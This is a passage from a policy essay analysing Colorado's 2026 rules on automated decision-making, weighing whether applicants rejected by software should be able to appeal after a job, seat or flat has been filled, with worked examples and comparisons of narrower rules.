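Some businesses want the right to appeal to start late. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), a letter from a trade association for technology firms, gives the example of software that produces a risk score on day 1, which an employer partly relies on when it acts on day 30. The association argues that people should be able to appeal only once a decision has a recognisable effect on them, because appeals against intermediate steps are "operationally infeasible". That is reasonable by itself, but combined with an exclusion for filled places, it could leave an applicant no time to appeal. If the employer rejected the applicant and hired someone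 else on day 30, the place would already be filled when the applicant was first able to appeal.

SIFMA, an association of financial firms, asked the attorney general to accept that software does not materially influence a decision if it only selects cases for human review. Whether that is right depends on what happens to the cases it doesn't select.

Even after the last offer, "no places left" can mean very different things. Suppose a firm with one post and a university with a thousand first-year seats have filled them all, and each then finds that its software wrongly rejected someone. If each person who accepted has an independent 1 per cent chance of dropping out, the firm has a 1 per cent chance of getting its post back, while the university can expect to get ten seats back. The chance that no student drops out is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, and even then one more student would make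 the year group only 0.1 per cent larger. The 2025 bill would presumably have refused both applicants an appeal.

Some consumer groups agree that the place has usually gone, but draw the opposite conclusion. The 2026 act gives a business 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), EPIC, CFA and the children's advocacy group Fairplay argue that it seldom is, because by then someone else probably has the job or flat. They think the business should therefore be liable without a chance to cure.

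They overstate the point, because a business could still offer money or the next vacancy. But a harm that can't be undone is usually a reason to take more care, not less. CCIA also listed the severity and reversibility of the effect on the applicant among the factors that should determine how much review is reasonable.

### Whether a remedy would wrong the holder

If Cleo could succeed only by taking C from Dan, his interests would count for a great deal. He accepted an offer in good faith and may have left another job or moved house for it. But the school can instead add a place, give Cleo priority next time or pay her, and Dan keeps C in each case.

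These remedies also have drawbacks, but only displacement takes a place from someone who already has it. A legislature can prevent this by forbidding displacement, without restricting review.

Displacement may not wrong the holder much if it comes early. An hour after the offer, Dan has probably not acted on it yet. After a year, he may have built his life around the place. The 2025 bill would have protected him equally in both cases, whereas the French and British authorities that withdrew thousands of offers did so within days.

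A better version of the premise is that appeals make places insecure. If every rejected applicant can appeal, everyone who wins a place could lose it because of someone else's complaint, even though most of them won it without any mistake. Dan might put off resigning from his old job. But a law that nobody can lose a place after starting would give him the same security from that date, and would still let Cleo find out what happened.

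Sometimes the person complaining is the one who had the place first. In another example in the August draft, a property company's software predicts that a low-income tenant won't pay the rent, and the company decides not to renew the lease. The software has counted alleged breaches of the lease, including some that an investigation had cleared the tenant of. If the company had already let the flat to someone else, the 2025 bill would arguably have barred the old tenant's appeal, giving more protection to the new tenant than to the one who had relied on the home longer.

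### Whether a review without the place is empty

The August draft partly accepts that a review has to be able to change something, since it defines a meaningful human review as one that could change the adverse outcome. The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable for severe and irreversible denials of a basic need, but the business can rebut this by proving that a review could not change the outcome. A landlord who had let the last flat might try to use that clause.

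What a review can change depends on which remedies exist. After a flat has been let, a review can still change the outcome for a rejected applicant if the landlord has to offer them the next flat, but not if the landlord owes them nothing. So it is circular for a legislature to provide no remedy and then cite the lack of one as its reason for refusing a review.

Suppose a background-check company has attached a stranger's court record to Cleo's file. Because of the record, a bank refuses her a loan and an employer rejects her for a job, which it gives to Dan. The bank can check the record and grant the loan. The employer can check it just as quickly but may have no job left to offer. This difference justifies different remedies, but it is harder to see why Cleo should be able to request human review from the bank and not from the employer, since the error and the work of checking it are the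 same.

Defenders can point out that the 2025 bill would have kept the right to correct data, so Cleo could have cleared her file without an appeal. That is a good answer for the court record, which is a matter of fact. It doesn't help if a model gives her 50 from an accurate file, because that right doesn't extend to scores. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this limit in an October comment for the United States Chamber of Commerce on the 2026 rules.

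The August draft describes two kinds of review for such cases. If the software seems to have malfunctioned, the business may correct it and decide again. If the software lacked relevant information or considered the wrong factors, the reviewer would normally look at further evidence from the applicant. In both cases the business must tell the applicant which kind of review it did and give reasons specific to the evidence.

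An applicant who can't have the place may still need those reasons to get another remedy. Cleo can't ask for money, or for priority next time, unless she can show that she would have had C, and the school has the records that would prove it. If she has no right to a review, she may in practice lose the other remedies too.

A review can also help people who didn't ask for one. Suppose an employer hires every month using software that can't read one examination board's certificates, which 40 of its 500 monthly applicants hold. One of the 40 asks for a review after the January job has been filled, and the reviewer finds the fault. That applicant still has no job, but once the fault is fixed, the software will read about 440 certificates over the other eleven months that it would have missed. If a clerk had mistyped that applicant's score instead, nobody else would have gained from the review.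 Excluding reviews once the place is filled treats both errors the same way.

### What it costs to review the losers

If 1,000 people apply for one job, at most one of the 999 rejected applicants should have had it, whereas a bank that rejects 999 borrowers could in principle have wronged all of them. A review is therefore less likely to get a rejected applicant a place than to get a rejected borrower a loan, and the difference grows with the number of applicants per place. This is the best cost-based reason to treat competitions differently.

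The total review time depends on how many people ask and how much the reviewer has to do. If all 77 applicants in the draft's example asked, and each review took half an hour, the employer would spend 38.5 hours on them. If one in ten asked, it would spend about four. The reviewer can also stop early. In the August draft's example about a shop's credit card, the reviewer only confirms that the software worked and that the applicant's credit score was too low. A reviewer in a competition could similarly correct the disputed fact and stop if the new score was still below the cutoff.

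In 2026 businesses complained mainly about volume, and most of their objections apply to loans as much as to jobs. CCIA warned that a right to review in routine matters such as shift changes would overwhelm firms. It wanted rules that let firms use proportionate methods for large numbers of decisions, instead of having a person review each one afresh. The law firm Seyfarth told employers in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) that the draft would turn human review into a staffed and documented process. The cost could fall heavily on small organisations because, as Zweifel-Keegan points out, the 2026 act covers deployers of every size. The August draft did, however, make size one factor in deciding what is reasonable.

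In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) objected in September to two of the draft's requirements for reviewers. The first was that, where feasible, the reviewer should be independent of the person who made the decision, which the Chamber thought small firms would struggle to arrange. The second was a ban on automated help with the review, which the Chamber expected to make it slow and expensive for firms with thousands of rejections.

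But neither CCIA's letter nor the Chamber's September comment asks for an exclusion for competitive decisions. CCIA's example of software that clearly influences a decision is a program that ranks job applicants so that only the top ones get interviews. In July, SIFMA (2026) asked the attorney general to confirm that "commercially reasonable" limits only the duty to provide human review, and that businesses must still answer requests for access and correction.

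Nobody seems to know how large the costs would be. In October Crenshaw complained that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of them, and CCIA's letter contains no figures either. Some of the cost is work that employers used to do. Staney describes firms buying ranking tools so that recruiters could review candidates faster, and the rules now call for recruiters to spend time at the same stage of hiring.

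### Who would change their behaviour

The but-for test gives applicants no reason to submit a false preference list, as long as the remedy is an added place. The risk of false lists is therefore a reason to choose the test carefully, but not a reason to abolish appeals.

Businesses were more worried about how people might use the process. CCIA feared that people would manipulate their data if firms had to name the sources. But the 2025 bill would have required notices to name the sources even where it allowed no appeal, so the exclusion would not have prevented that manipulation.

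Crenshaw raised a more serious problem. The August draft required businesses to suspend a rejection, where possible, during a correction or review, so an applicant could keep the decision on hold indefinitely by sending a new document each time the business finished. This matters more in a competition for a job than in a loan application, because an applicant with no chance could delay the job for everyone else, including the person who should get it. Crenshaw asked for a limit on repeated requests. Allowing each applicant one request with one deadline would remove most of the problem without abolishing appeals.

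The exclusion would also affect how institutions behave. Suppose a city hospital and a country hospital each have one nursing post, and each hospital's software wrongly records that the best applicant has no licence. The city hospital makes an offer to its second choice, who accepts within the hour. The country hospital sends every applicant its reasons and waits ten days before appointing anyone. Under the 2025 bill, only the country hospital's applicant would have been able to appeal. The city hospital made the same mistake but would have avoided an appeal by filling its post faster.

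The city hospital may have hurried for good reasons, such as empty shifts, but its applicant would still lose the appeal because of something the hospital did. A time limit normally gives someone a chance to act before it expires, but under the exclusion the institution that made the mistake would set the limit and would not have to tell the applicant.

### Doubts about human reviewers

All of this assumes that a human reviewer would usually be right. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a Psyche essay prompted by the algorithmic exam grades of 2020, cites a substantial body of research finding that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The essay traces the finding to a 1954 paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl, written when researchers were comparing crude statistical tools with clinicians' judgement, and argues that it still holds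 for modern systems.

The essay also discusses MiDAS, Michigan's computer system for unemployment claims. About 85 per cent of the 40,195 claims that its algorithm labelled fraudulent between 2013 and 2015 were not fraudulent. When staff worked with the system, about 44 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong, which the essay describes as not much better than flipping a coin. But if 5 per cent of claims are fraudulent, about 95 per cent of accusations made by flipping a coin would be wrong. Staff may have handled different cases from the algorithm, but these figures are more encouraging about human involvement than the essay suggests.

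The research is about prediction, for example whether a person can improve on a model's guess about who will do well in a job. A reviewer who checks whether Cleo's certificate shows 50 or 70 isn't predicting anything. The doubts are much stronger when the reviewer has to decide whether a model underestimated her.

Reviewers also make mistakes in one direction, because they see only the people who lost. Suppose 100 rejected applicants ask for a review and 5 have a good case. A reviewer who upholds 80 per cent of the good cases and 10 per cent of the bad ones will on average uphold 4 good cases and 9.5 bad ones, so about 70 per cent of the successful cases would be mistaken. If applicants had to identify a wrong fact and prove it, the reviewer might uphold only 1 per cent of the bad cases, and about four in five successful cases would be right.

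The essay's other objection is that families with money and confidence are more likely to appeal, so reviews may mostly correct errors that harmed them, and may also change some grades that were right. Pupils whose grades were too high keep them. In a competition, a school's added places can then go to the families who least need help. An institution can reduce the unfairness by checking every file that may have the same fault, whether or not the applicant complained.

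The essay therefore recommends a compulsory audit or an ombudsman instead of individual appeals. It argues that people should have a right to a well-calibrated instrument, and that a regulator can judge calibration better than a series of complainants can. Audits and appeals are good at finding different errors. One example is the earlier pool of 500 applicants, with 40 unreadable certificates.

| Method | Chance of finding the unreadable certificates | Chance of finding a typing error in one file |
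|---|---|---|
| An auditor checks 50 files at random | About 99% | 10% |
| Each affected applicant has a 5% chance of asking for a review | 87% | 5% |
| Every applicant sees the recorded data and checks it | Almost certain | Almost certain |

The last row is optimistic, since not everyone will check. But Cleo has a stronger reason than anyone else to check her file. An audit is a good substitute for appeals when a fault affects many applicants, but a poor one when it affects only one.

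### Narrower rules

Legislators who share some of the worries behind the exclusion could address them with a narrower rule. The table compares four such rules for three ways Cleo could miss out on C, where the recorded cutoff is Dan's score of 60. In the last column, a model's score varies between runs, and Cleo scored 59 on the run that counted.

| Rule | A clerk enters 50 for Cleo's 70 | A model gives her accurate file 50, not 70 | A model gives her 59 in one run |
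|---|---|---|---|
| Review, but nobody loses a place | Review, no right to C | Review, no right to C | Review, no right to C |
| Ten-day wait before the place is final | C, if she complains in time | C, if the reviewer agrees | Depends on the employer's rule for repeat runs |
| Review only within five points of the cutoff | No review | No review | Review |
| Review only of factual errors | Review | No review | No review |

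**Keeping the review and limiting the remedy.** Dan would keep C, and Cleo would get a review, reasons and a corrected file. If she would otherwise have had C, the school would owe her a payment or priority next time. The 2026 act is close to this rule but doesn't provide the payment or the priority. The main drawback is that Cleo could prove that C should have been hers and still not get it. And if each error found costs the employer money, a reviewer who works for the employer has a reason not to find any. The August draft tried to prevent this by protecting reviewers from retaliation and from steering by senior managers, and Crenshaw asked the attorney general to drop the protection from retaliation.

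A law could require a short pause before places become final. The graduate student Kerry Thornhill, whose comment on the October draft appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. Crenshaw objected that a pause during a 45-day review could significantly delay hiring, and argued that no pause should apply to time-sensitive decisions. If a job counts as time-sensitive whenever the employer wants to fill it soon, hardly any applicants would benefit from the pause.

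A ten-day wait is less disruptive than an open-ended pause, because everyone knows when it will end unless somebody complains. But it delays many single-job appointments for each error it corrects. If one competition in fifty has an error that an applicant would notice within ten days, fifty employers with one post each would leave their posts empty for a total of 500 days to correct one error. A university that fills a thousand seats in one round waits only once, and can do so months before term. The rule therefore suits large allocations with a fixed calendar. It doesn't help applicants who learn of an error later, and a hospital with a donated liver can't wait at all.

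Reviewing only applicants near the cutoff saves the most work, since a person ranked 600th for one job is unlikely to be the right choice. But it excludes the people with the largest errors. A clerk who mistypes a score can move an applicant by any number of points, and the nurse whose licence goes unrecorded may drop to the bottom of the list. Cleo is ten points below the cutoff because of the mistake she wants to complain about. The applicants who do get a review mostly lost by a point or two, often through random variation, and there may be no corrected match to restore for them.

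The rule works better if it depends on the score the applicant claims instead of the recorded one. Cleo says that her 50 should be 70, which is above the cutoff of 60, so she qualifies. Someone who says that their 40 should be 45 does not qualify. This requires the institution to tell applicants the cutoff, which for a single job is the score of the person it hired.

**Reviewing only factual errors.** CCIA wanted the extent of review to depend partly on whether a person has identified a specific factual error or simply disagrees with the outcome. Factual complaints are quicker to check, and a reviewer is less likely to uphold one wrongly. But facts can be hard to separate from judgements. Thornhill gives the example of an employer that records four months of relevant experience for someone who needed twelve. The applicant might say that the record is wrong, that the employer misapplied the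 requirement, or that it drew the wrong inference from the record. The first complaint is clearly factual and the last is not, but a dispute over whether experience is "relevant" could be either.

Under this rule, applicants could no longer complain that a model misjudged accurate data, even if it had misjudged thousands of people in the same way. For example, a hospital that ranks patients by predicted spending may misjudge a sick patient even when every figure in the patient's file is correct. An auditor, a regulator or the institution itself would have to look for such faults. Businesses and their critics disagreed about how far Colorado should require businesses to do so. At the October hearing, a lawyer for EPIC said that many of the draft rules would let businesses continue to avoid responsibility for harm. On the same day, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer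 Compliance Window*, business groups asked the attorney general to reconsider the rules, partly because they had little time to prepare.
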